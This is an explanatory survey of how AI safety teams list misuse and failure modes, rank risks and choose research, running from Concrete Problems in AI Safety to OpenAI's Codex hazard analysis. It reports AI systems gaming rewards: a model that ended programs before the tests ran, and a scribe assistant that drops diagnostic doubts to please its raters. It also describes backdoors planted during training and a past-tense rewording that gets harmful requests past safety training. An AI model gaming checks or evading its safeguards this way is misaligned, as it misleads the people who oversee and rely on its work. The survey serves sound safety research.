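# How AI safety teams catalogue misuse and failure, rank the risks and plan research on future capabilities

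## What safety teams list and how a list becomes research

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People in the field list the ways people could misuse an AI system and the ways a system could go wrong on its own. They can't work on every entry at once, so they rank them and use the ranking to guide their research. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have worked this way for decades. AI teams have the added problem that many of their entries concern things no AI system can do yet.

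An ordinary product can show what goes on a safety team's list. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the letter to the patient's family doctor. A clerk with a login could get it to write that a healthy friend needs strong opioids, which the friend then sells. The assistant could also mistake one drug name for another and recommend the wrong tablets in a letter, without anyone intending harm.

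A subtler problem comes from the assistant's training. The developers wanted accurate letters, but they trained the assistant on ratings from busy doctors, who tend to approve letters that are short and sound certain. The assistant has learned to win approval by leaving out doubts about a diagnosis, even though it can list those doubts correctly when asked.

Honest errors like the misheard drug already occur in practice. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England had found such mistakes. Twenty-seven AI scribes are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) described a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found that her medical letter recorded a drug habit she had never had.

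### The vocabulary

The clerk's letter is a case of **misuse**: a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A **failure mode** is a distinct way an AI system can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Confusing two drug names is one failure mode, and dropping an allergy from the letter is another. **Misalignment** means an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, as with the missing doubts. It makes sense to list failure modes and misalignment separately because they can need different fixes. A better microphone would help with the misheard drug but not with the missing doubts.

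Lists of AI risks group failures in different ways. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate mistakes from misalignment by asking whether the system knew, in a very loose sense, that its developers would not want the result. They expect ordinary testing to deal with most mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts unreliable output and loss of human control under one heading, malfunctions. Lists that cover the same risks can therefore be hard to compare.

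**Structural risk** is harm that arises from many actors and incentives together, with no single system or person at fault. For example, every hospital in a region might buy the assistant and dismiss the typists who used to catch errors, because its neighbours have done so and budgets now assume it. One hospital that kept its typists would lose money and change very little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse hides such causes. Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky stops would look bad beside competitors' cars. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, and a list with only "vision failure" on it would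 have led researchers to improve the vision and overlook the competitive pressure.

A **hazard** is a condition of a system that can lead to harm if circumstances are bad enough. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis (a systematic search for hazards, their causes and their consequences), gives the example of a nuclear plant, where a release of radioactive material is a hazard whichever way the wind blows. The wind affects whether anyone dies, but engineers can control only the release. For the hospital, the hazard is that a letter with the wrong drug leaves the building unchecked. The patient's allergy, like the wind, affects whether harm follows but is outside the hospital's control.

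**Risk** combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An unchecked letter about vitamins and one about blood thinners present the same hazard, but the risk is much greater with blood thinners because a mistake could do more harm.

The word "hazard" is used more loosely in AI than in older fields. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats a model's capabilities as hazards when they can serve both good and bad ends. Under the handbook's rules, a hazard must be a state that designers never want, so "aircraft in flight" does not count, and many of these capabilities would not either. The assistant's knowledge of drugs would also be excluded, because the assistant needs it to write letters.

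A **threat model** is a description of who or what could cause a harm, by what means and under what conditions. For the forged letter, it might describe a clerk with a valid login and a buyer for the pills, in a hospital where nobody compares letters with patient records. A **pathway** is one sequence of steps by which a threat model could end in harm. The clerk requests the letter, the family doctor believes it, a pharmacy hands over the opioids, the friend sells them, and a buyer takes an overdose. A safeguard at any of these steps breaks the sequence. *Dimensional Characterization* fairly objects that "threat model" implies an attacker, when some AI risks have none, but AI companies use the term widely.

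**Uplift** is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of carrying out a task, compared with the tools they already had. If a forger fools the family doctor 20 times in 100 with a word processor and 22 times in 100 with the assistant, the uplift is two percentage points, and the entry looks less alarming. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, which compare people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools, such as the internet.

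A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer says it needs extra safeguards. For example, the assistant's developer might promise to restrict the assistant to verified doctors once readers accept its forged letters as often as real ones. OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat models, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that thresholds are weak because they use ability as a stand-in for risk. A threshold for forged letters doesn't account for how many forgers there are or whether pharmacists telephone to check.

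### Ranking by expected harm

Safety engineers compare unlike harms by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity. Adding up the products gives the expected harm:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and $s_i$ is its severity in whatever common unit the team has picked.

Suppose the hospital sends 100,000 letters a year. Two in every hundred contain a small error that somebody has to make a phone call about, which counts as one point of harm. One letter in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, which counts as 5,000 points. The small errors add up to 100,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 2,000 points a year, and the injuries to 100,000 × 0.00001 × 5,000 = 5,000 points. Serious injury ranks first, even though the hospital expects only about one a year, compared with 2,000 phone calls.

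If the "one in 100,000" figure is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the ranking is unreliable.

| Chance that a letter causes a serious injury | Expected harm from injuries per year | Expected harm from small errors per year | Chance of a year with no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 | under 0.01% |

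In the top row the order reverses and the phone calls rank first. In the bottom row the injuries outweigh them 25 to 1. Waiting a year and seeing no injury would nearly rule out the worst rate. It would do little to distinguish one in a million from one in 100,000, because a year without injury is only about two and a half times as likely at the lower rate.

The rates of common errors are much easier to estimate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found invented material in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. That is about 190 sentences, 84 of them with serious inventions, which is plenty for estimating a rate.

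Severe errors are rarer. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained invented details and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The average error scored 0.57 on a harm scale with a maximum of 7, and only three errors scored 4 (potential permanent harm) or higher. An estimate of how often such a tool causes permanent harm would depend on those three errors.

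The ranking depends on the severity scale as much as on the probabilities. Putting Kornblith's scores straight into the formula would count one potentially permanent injury as equal to four errors with a score of 1. In the invented example, an injury counted as much as 5,000 phone calls. Neither figure is a measurement, so somebody has to decide how many phone calls equal an injury.

Older industries have firmer numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Some teams split a misuse into steps and estimate each one, which at least shows which parts are guesses.

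### Four steps, and who takes them

Safety teams list possible harms, rank them, choose research, and check the list against events, though often not in that order.

Ordinary risk management mostly lacks a step for choosing research. In the standard process, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation finds its risks, analyses them, and reduces them until they are acceptable. This assumes that somebody knows how to reduce them. The hospital can deal with forged letters without research, by having pharmacists telephone the ward. Nobody has an equally simple fix for an assistant that has learned to please its raters, so that risk may deserve a research project even if it ranks lower on expected harm.

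O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this choice in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105, and 53 did so. The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's two average scores, for a maximum of 25.

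Research on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 for importance × 4.25 for tractability). But only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had given a 4 instead of a 5, the score would have been 19.83 and the area would have ranked third. Oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) scored 19.70, arguably a more reliable result because nine people rated each statement. Eight areas, including access control and the study of how models reason internally, scored high on importance but low on progress for the money. They probably need larger and longer programmes, which will always score low on a two-year test.

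Checking against events means asking whether the predicted harms happened and whether any unlisted harms did. Public databases of AI incidents help, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that these databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may collect the cases that attract attention, regardless of how likely or severe they are. The invented drug habit in the mushroom example makes a news story, but a letter that leaves out an allergy may never be noticed.

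Four kinds of organisation share the work. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have safety teams with direct access to the models, including unreleased ones, and to their training records. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do their own research, and the institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Universities, such as Oxford, where Ziosi works, produce many of the surveys and catalogues. Non-profits, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where O'Brien works, cover some of what the others leave out. Outsiders can publish what a company might prefer to keep quiet, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers leave much of what they know about training data and internal tests undisclosed. An outside team may therefore be ranking risks without the most useful evidence.

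### Choosing before the evidence exists

Often nobody has that evidence. Shah and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma," because work on safeguards against severe harms has to start before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. A false alarm matters less for a research team, since a wasted project does less damage than a bad law. But starting late is just as harmful, because some safeguards take years to develop.

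Several AI companies faced this problem in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies' tests neither showed nor ruled out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, which they could do only because people had worked on such safeguards before the question became urgent.

In the meantime, teams have indirect evidence from theoretical arguments, modelling exercises, and controlled laboratory studies of weaker systems. This evidence can suggest a probability for a risk already on the list. It helps much less with a risk nobody has thought of, which is in effect counted as zero in the sum. For example, researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get it past a model's safety training. A tester who had not thought of this trivial trick would have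 had no reason to test for it.

Shah and colleagues handle the dilemma by preparing for abilities that could plausibly emerge over the next several increases in scale and leaving more speculative dangers for later. They openly assume that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps when computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast under this assumption, as long as there is some warning before each step. If the assumption is wrong, a new capability could appear before a team has begun the research meant to make it safe.

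## The first lists of accidents and malicious uses, 2016 to 2021

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) planned research before the evidence existed by picking only problems that people could already test. They described five ways a machine learning system could do harm by accident, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. This definition covers both failure modes and misalignment. They set misuse aside in a line near the end. Another group took up misuse in 2018, and two further lists in 2021 covered both accidents and misuse.

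### Five accidents in one office

In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this encouraged vague speculation, and that ordinary systems already had the same problems on a smaller scale. They proposed experiments for each problem, some as simple as moving a block in a simulated room while avoiding vases. They chose the five problems because researchers could start work on them straight away, and did not rank them or estimate their probability or severity.

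Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose it earns a reward for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way. Knocking the vase over is faster, and the reward takes no account of vases. This is a *side effect*. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has sockets, walls and countless other things to damage. A more general fix is to penalise change itself:

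$$R' = R - \lambda \, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $d(s_t, s_0)$ is the difference between the office now and the office at the start, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. The penalty also covers changes that people make, so if someone brings in a chair, the robot can raise its score by carrying it out again. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the office with how it would look if the robot had stood still. This comparison fails when the robot is carrying something heavy, because stopping suddenly can then cause harm.

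Researchers followed this up. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated tests. In one, a system has to reach a goal without making irreversible changes to its surroundings. Another group developed inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as an incomplete account of what the designer wants. This method avoided side effects to some degree.

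*Reward hacking* is when a system scores well on its task in a way its designers did not want. A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can switch off its camera. One that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If designers reward the robot for using bleach because good cleaning uses a lot of it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

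Reward hacking is the best documented of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues already had real cases, including a circuit that engineers had evolved by computer to keep time but that instead picked up radio signals from a nearby PC. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to pass by ending the program before all the tests had run.

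*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system when proper checks take too much time or effort to do often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Its owners could ask the staff whether anything has gone missing, but they can't ask after every bin. In training they would use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can pass this check by hiding the dirt under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing a learning system its reward in only 10% of its attempts, to see whether it still learned nearly as quickly as it would if it saw every reward. The hospital assistant raises the same problem, because the doctors who rate its letters are busy. Scalable oversight has become harder since 2016, because AI systems now produce work that is too long or too specialised for many raters to check.

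*Safe exploration* means learning by trial and error without causing a disaster, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers often hard-code rules to prevent such disasters. A robot helicopter, for instance, can be programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when the engineers know all the dangers in advance. This problem probably matters least of the five today, since language models learn mostly from text and from practice in sealed-off computer environments, where a mistake does little damage. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't give it a separate heading in 2021, although side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift all reappear on their list under new names.

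*Distributional shift* occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. A robot that learned its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office dog with soap. Such systems are often just as confident when they are wrong, so nobody gets a warning. Statisticians have a partial remedy, which is to give each training example a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

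Here $p_0(x)$ is how often input $x$ appeared in training, and $p^*(x)$ is how often it appears in use. If 1% of a speech system's training recordings were noisy and 20% of real calls are, each noisy recording counts 20 times. Any estimate of the system's accuracy then depends heavily on a few recordings. The method also assumes that the right answer for each input is the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption, so the method could fail silently.

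### Attackers, and a second cleaning robot

The 2016 work had left out malicious use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how people who wanted to cause harm would use AI technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) drew its list of threats from a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. On the first day participants heard talks on neglected risks, then worked in groups on possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable, but nobody ranked the threats. The report had 26 authors, including Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

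They sorted attacks into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking. Physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with drones or hijacked self-driving cars. Political security covers attacks on a society's ability to hold free and truthful debates, for example through surveillance, targeted propaganda or faked videos. The domains overlap, since a hacker who takes over a car attacks both digital and physical security.

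In every domain they expected AI to change threats in three ways:

- **Existing threats would expand.** Spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim, takes skilled labour. With automation more people could do it, more often, and against victims who were not worth the trouble before. The fraudster might not even need to speak the victim's language.
- **New threats would appear.** Some attacks are beyond any human team, such as imitating a particular person's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a swarm. Others exploit weaknesses in AI itself. A few altered pixels can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign.
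- **The typical attack would change in character.** Mass phishing is cheap and rarely works, while spear phishing works better but costs more. AI weakens this trade-off, so attacks should become more effective and more finely targeted. They should also become harder to trace.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes short fictional scenarios to make attacks that use AI easier to picture. In one, a cleaning robot waits in a finance ministry's underground car park until two of the ministry's own robots of the same brand pass on patrol, then follows them into the service lift. On the day of the attack it collects litter and sweeps corridors until it recognises the minister through its camera, then drives up to her and explodes. The buyer had paid cash at an office supply store in Potsdam, and several hundred such robots sell in the Berlin area every week.

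Unlike the robot with the vase, this one does exactly what its owner wants, so better training would not have saved the minister, though a check at the car park door might have. Like any pathway, the scenario helps identify where a safeguard could go, but not how likely the attack is. Brundage and colleagues warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in early 2018, found no publicly documented attack that used AI. It did describe demonstrations by security researchers, such as a system that wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests and got many people to click on a link that could have been malicious. Face-swapped "deepfake" videos had spread online in late 2017, while the report was still in progress, and deepfakes were later used for fraud. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid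 out about $25 million after being deceived by deepfakes of colleagues on a video call.

They also asked whether companies could guard against misuse by letting customers use a model through a central service without giving them its technical details. Most people now use the strongest commercial models this way, which lets the developer refuse a request or close an account.

### Joining the two traditions

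By 2021, people worried about accidents and people worried about attackers both had large language models to study. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They drew the risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and society, and from news reports and the work of civil society groups.

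| Area | How the harm arises | One of its entries |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or toxic language from its training data | Worse performance for some social groups |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | Leaks of private data |
| Misinformation harms | The model produces false or poor information | Harm from bad medical or legal advice |
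| Malicious uses | A person uses the model to cause harm | Fraud and impersonation scams |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Users trust a conversational system too much or treat it as human | Exploiting that trust to obtain private information |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups far more than others | Greater inequality and worse jobs |

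Malicious uses are misuse as defined earlier, and the harms from automation are close to structural risk. Most of the rest are failure modes.

Sorting risks by origin helps safety teams choose research. A model can leak someone's address because the address was in its training data, so developers can reduce the risk by cleaning the data. A model can also correctly guess a user's religion from patterns in what other people have written. Both feel like the same invasion of privacy to the user, but deleting that user's records won't prevent the guess, so the developer has to limit what the application will infer.

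Weidinger and colleagues also sorted the risks by evidence, marking each as "observed" or "anticipated". They marked all three misinformation risks as observed and all four malicious uses as anticipated. Disinformation was a borderline case. A student had used the language model GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on the technology site Hacker News, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. Bots had also flooded an American public consultation in 2017. "Anticipated" was still fair, because the student was giving a demonstration and the bots were older than GPT-3. The label would have to change now that AI companies publish records of people using language models for scams, influence campaigns and hacking.

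On misinformation, they argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. They also predicted that making models larger would not fully eliminate false statements. Some of their evidence is now outdated, such as early models that could not reliably distinguish "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly", which current models do easily. But the prediction has held up well, since AI-written clinical notes still contain invented material.

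They left out any risk that depended on abilities several years away. Hendrycks and colleagues looked further ahead. Steinhardt was a co-author again, as was John Schulman, also from the 2016 paper. They still wanted problems that were ready for research, but they concentrated on those likely to get worse as AI systems became more capable, or to become harder within the decade. They ended up with four:

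- **Robustness**: building systems that withstand attackers and very rare events.
- **Monitoring**: detecting malicious use, unreliable predictions and hidden functions.
- **Alignment**: giving systems goals that represent human values, and having them pursue those goals safely.
- **Systemic safety**: using machine learning to make a system's surroundings safer, for example by defending against cyberattacks.

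The headings here describe defences, so accidents and misuse are mixed together under them. An anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual activity, can warn an operator about a malfunction or about a criminal trying something new. An attacker might plant a "backdoor", a hidden flaw, in a face-recognition lock during its training, so that the door opens for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. The tools that find such a flaw may also find dangerous abilities that nobody planted. This arrangement helps a research team see where one tool would serve against several risks, but it scatters misuse across the headings, so a risk manager cannot easily see how much attention misuse gets.

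Hendrycks and colleagues also urged large research groups to test their models for hazardous abilities. Models sometimes gained skills that nobody had trained them for, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic. AI companies now run such tests routinely and use them to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the same four headings for its own safety agenda. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares these headings with the 2016 list and notes their wider scope, which includes monitoring and systemic effects.

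### What the lists missed

The most serious gap is biological weapons, the risk that led several AI companies to add safeguards in 2025. None of the attack scenarios from 2018 involves a pathogen, even though a member of a biosecurity organisation attended the workshop. Brundage and colleagues did foresee that AI could make unskilled attackers more capable, but their example was a self-aiming sniper rifle.

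By 2023 the emphasis had changed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) put bioterrorism first among malicious uses. It cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-design AI system for toxicity. Within six hours the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. These were only designs, and making and spreading such a substance takes much more. The paper also gave races between companies or countries their own category. The 2018 report had deliberately excluded "race to the bottom" pressures, though it called them real and urgent.

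The early lists partly covered groups of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues described drone swarms and crowds of software agents that overwhelm a website, but only as an attacker's tools. Amodei and colleagues noted in a footnote that an agent that delegates work to other agents might find them working against its real goals. Such delegation is now common, as companies assign teams of agents to a single job.

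Hendrycks and colleagues used a real accident, the "Flash Crash" of 2010, to argue that systems should be able to endure rare events. Automated trading systems had overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Such a loop can form between programs that would each behave sensibly alone, but none of the four lists has an entry for harm that arises between agents.

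## OpenAI's hazard analysis of the Codex model

The early lists covered AI systems in general. In 2021 OpenAI examined one model, Codex, which it had trained on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Codex was a language model that could turn a short English description into a working program. A related model powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types.

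Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) described in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* how OpenAI looked for hazards in offering a code-writing model to customers. They borrowed the procedure from engineers of safety-critical systems, who usually know what their system does and how its parts tend to fail. Nobody knew this about models that write code, so Khlaaf and colleagues measured what Codex could do before they listed hazards, rated them and proposed controls.

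One of the hazards OpenAI found with Codex was faulty code that looks right. Such code leads to harm when a programmer relies on it without checking, and the hazard came up at every step of the analysis.

### What Codex could do in 2021

Khlaaf and colleagues graded the difficulty of the request rather than the complexity of the resulting program. The usual measures of a program's complexity, such as the number of possible routes through its code, help to predict bugs but don't show how hard the original request was. "Write the control software for an aircraft" is a high-level request because it states an aim and leaves the whole design open, whereas "Return the larger of these two numbers" leaves almost nothing to decide. The researchers also looked at the kind of reasoning each request called for.

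| What the request involved | What Codex managed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that depend on each other | Two or three variables | Four or more, especially in unfamiliar requests |
| Reasoning about time | Short rules, such as never dividing by zero or when to leave a loop | Longer or more unusual rules |
| Concurrency (several processes running at once) | Nothing correct | Sharing and synchronisation between processes |
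| Randomness and machine learning | Random numbers, and routine machine learning code that a user could easily correct | Unusual requests |
| Design of a whole system | One function or module | Anything spread over several modules |

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early model, on short Python exercises in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced it. A specially tuned version of the largest model solved about a third of them on the first attempt. In one example with four variables, they asked Codex to add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return the product of all four. It left *w* unchanged and multiplied only two of the four variables.

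Chen and colleagues also measured how much Codex's pass rate fell as requests grew longer. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and chained them together. A person who can combine two such steps can usually combine seven, but each extra step divided Codex's pass rate by two or three. Five extra steps would therefore leave between 1/32 and 1/243 of the original rate.

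The findings in the table are less exact because they rest on experts' judgment of the output. A single word in the request often determined whether Codex answered correctly, and Codex did best on common exercises, which it had probably seen in training. It began to have trouble at roughly four variables.

Codex also called functions that did not exist. Programmers usually notice this error because the program stops. Code that runs but gives a wrong answer is more dangerous, and Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote more of it when its prompt contained other people's mistakes.

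### The flawed-prompt experiment

The researchers took 30 exercises and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. One exercise is to list the planets between two given planets. The flawed solution is correct only when the first planet given is closer to the Sun, so it works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury.

Chen and colleagues then tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 exercises. Before each exercise the model saw three correct solutions to other exercises, three flawed ones, or none. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

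Codex wrote worse code after flawed examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened as the models got larger. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. With no examples, Codex still did significantly worse than after correct ones. This is probably because Codex had learned to imitate code on GitHub, where bugs tend to be followed by more bugs.

Chen and colleagues called this misalignment. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it produces B when the user wants A, even though it could have produced A and could tell that the user wanted A. The same model wrote better code when given correct examples, which is good evidence that it could have produced A. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because they assumed, without testing it, that a little extra training would let the model detect the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the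 flawed examples had simply confused the model, because similar bugs are common on GitHub.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, praised the experiment in his *Alignment Newsletter*. A reader objected that a model trained to find the most probable continuation was doing exactly what it was trained to do. Shah replied that he cared about whether the model solved his problem, not what it was trained for. His view fits the definition of misalignment used here, since OpenAI did not intend Codex to add bugs. It also matters for choosing research, because a larger model would have helped if Codex had merely lacked skill, but in this experiment the gap grew with model size.

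Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper, tried to turn the experiment into a research programme. In *Call for research on evaluating alignment* she suggested putting common misconceptions into a trivia quiz to see whether a language model's other answers got worse, and she offered to fund such work.

Other researchers later measured related effects. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested models on unfinished programs into which a single potential bug had been inserted. The pass rate of one small model fell by more than half. This test is harder than the 2021 one because the flaw is in the program the model has to finish. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on bug-prone code. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of it correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary code, and 44.44% of the bugs the models produced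 were identical to historical ones. These models are now old, but the results make it less likely that the problem was peculiar to Codex.

### How OpenAI rated the hazards

Khlaaf and colleagues found the standard severity scales too narrow for language models, so they wrote their own. They counted four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with real consequences. A wrong answer would count if it affected a medical decision, but not if it were about whom a celebrity is dating.

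For probability they used five levels from an American military safety standard. Each combination of severity and probability leads to a decision:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Catastrophic**: for example death or permanent total disability | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
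| **2. Critical**: for example harm that puts several people in hospital, or serious errors affecting many | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| **3. Major**: for example injury or serious errors affecting a few people | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
| **4. Minor**: for example injury or error without long-term harm | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

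"Unacceptable" means that the company should stop operations and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" leaves the decision to senior managers.

Such an index normally multiplies probability by severity, as in a calculation of expected harm. Khlaaf and colleagues lacked the data for this and relied on judgement. In their table, a minor harm can never rate worse than "acceptable with review", however many people suffer it, whereas in an expected-harm calculation enough minor harms can outweigh a rare injury.

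OpenAI rated faulty code as critical and probable, which makes the risk unacceptable. In its example, a programmer using Copilot to improve a program enters code with a bug, and Copilot adds more defects. The resulting software endangers the privacy and security of everyone who later uses it. The controls were tools that scan code for flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. OpenAI expected these to lower the probability from "probable" to "occasional", and planned to check this by having testers try to provoke failures and people evaluate the code.

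That one step down changes the decision from stopping operations to asking senior managers. But Khlaaf and colleagues had no measurement to support that step, and they said that how much each control reduces a risk was still an open question.

Khlaaf and colleagues also asked who would bear the harm. Codex sometimes suggested code that allowed only two genders, so an application built with that code could misgender people. The harm might look small when averaged over all users, but it would fall mostly on one group. They called this distribution a critical consideration for the rating, but the table has no column for it, so two analysts could easily give it different weight.

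Another example from OpenAI's analysis shows how a rating can go out of date. A malicious group might use a code model to help build a weapons system. OpenAI rated this hazard catastrophic but improbable, and therefore acceptable with review, because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. A model able to design whole systems might raise the likelihood to "occasional", which would make the hazard unacceptable. OpenAI recommended testing the model's abilities throughout the product's life, which is close to the later idea of a capability threshold. It also expected that limiting how often people could use the model would reduce the severity from catastrophic to major. This is less convincing, because such limits would slow the work without making a finished weapon less deadly.

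### The priority risks and proposed controls

Khlaaf and colleagues grouped their most pressing risks by source, without ranking them against each other:

- **Applications:** biased or insecure code, easier construction of weapons and other safety-critical systems, and cheaper machine learning for disinformation, deepfakes and surveillance.
- **Alignment:** code that repeats the mistakes in a prompt, and wrong solutions that look correct to novices.
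- **Design:** poor documentation, interfaces that encourage too much confidence, and programmers who trust the model and miss details they would otherwise have spotted.
- **Law:** unclear liability for copied or wrongly licensed code, and breaches of export controls.
- **Economy and environment:** lost jobs, unequal access to the tools, and energy use.

Chen and colleagues nicknamed the over-reliance problem "falling asleep at the wheel". It belongs under design because a better model would not necessarily solve it. They thought better models might even make it harder to keep people alert. STPA, which a later section covers, looks for such problems in the feedback between a system and the people who control it.

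The researchers recommended choosing controls by a principle from British safety law, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, a company weighs the safety gained by each control against its cost. A company could immediately limit how much each customer used the model, watch for unusual activity and scan suggested code for known weaknesses. It could also make the model wait until a user had typed "fem" before suggesting "female", so that the model did not guess someone's gender from an "f".

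To reduce over-reliance, the hazard analysis suggested marking the code that came from the model and adding a delay between requests, so that programmers had a reason to read the code. It also recommended that the documentation state how much expertise a user needs to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their longer-term proposals included building models that ask about unclear requests, rewarding people who report bias, and removing code useful for deepfakes or hacking from the training data. Several of these were themselves research problems. Chen and colleagues had also asked for experiments to find which interfaces keep programmers vigilant, since a warning in the documentation might not be enough.

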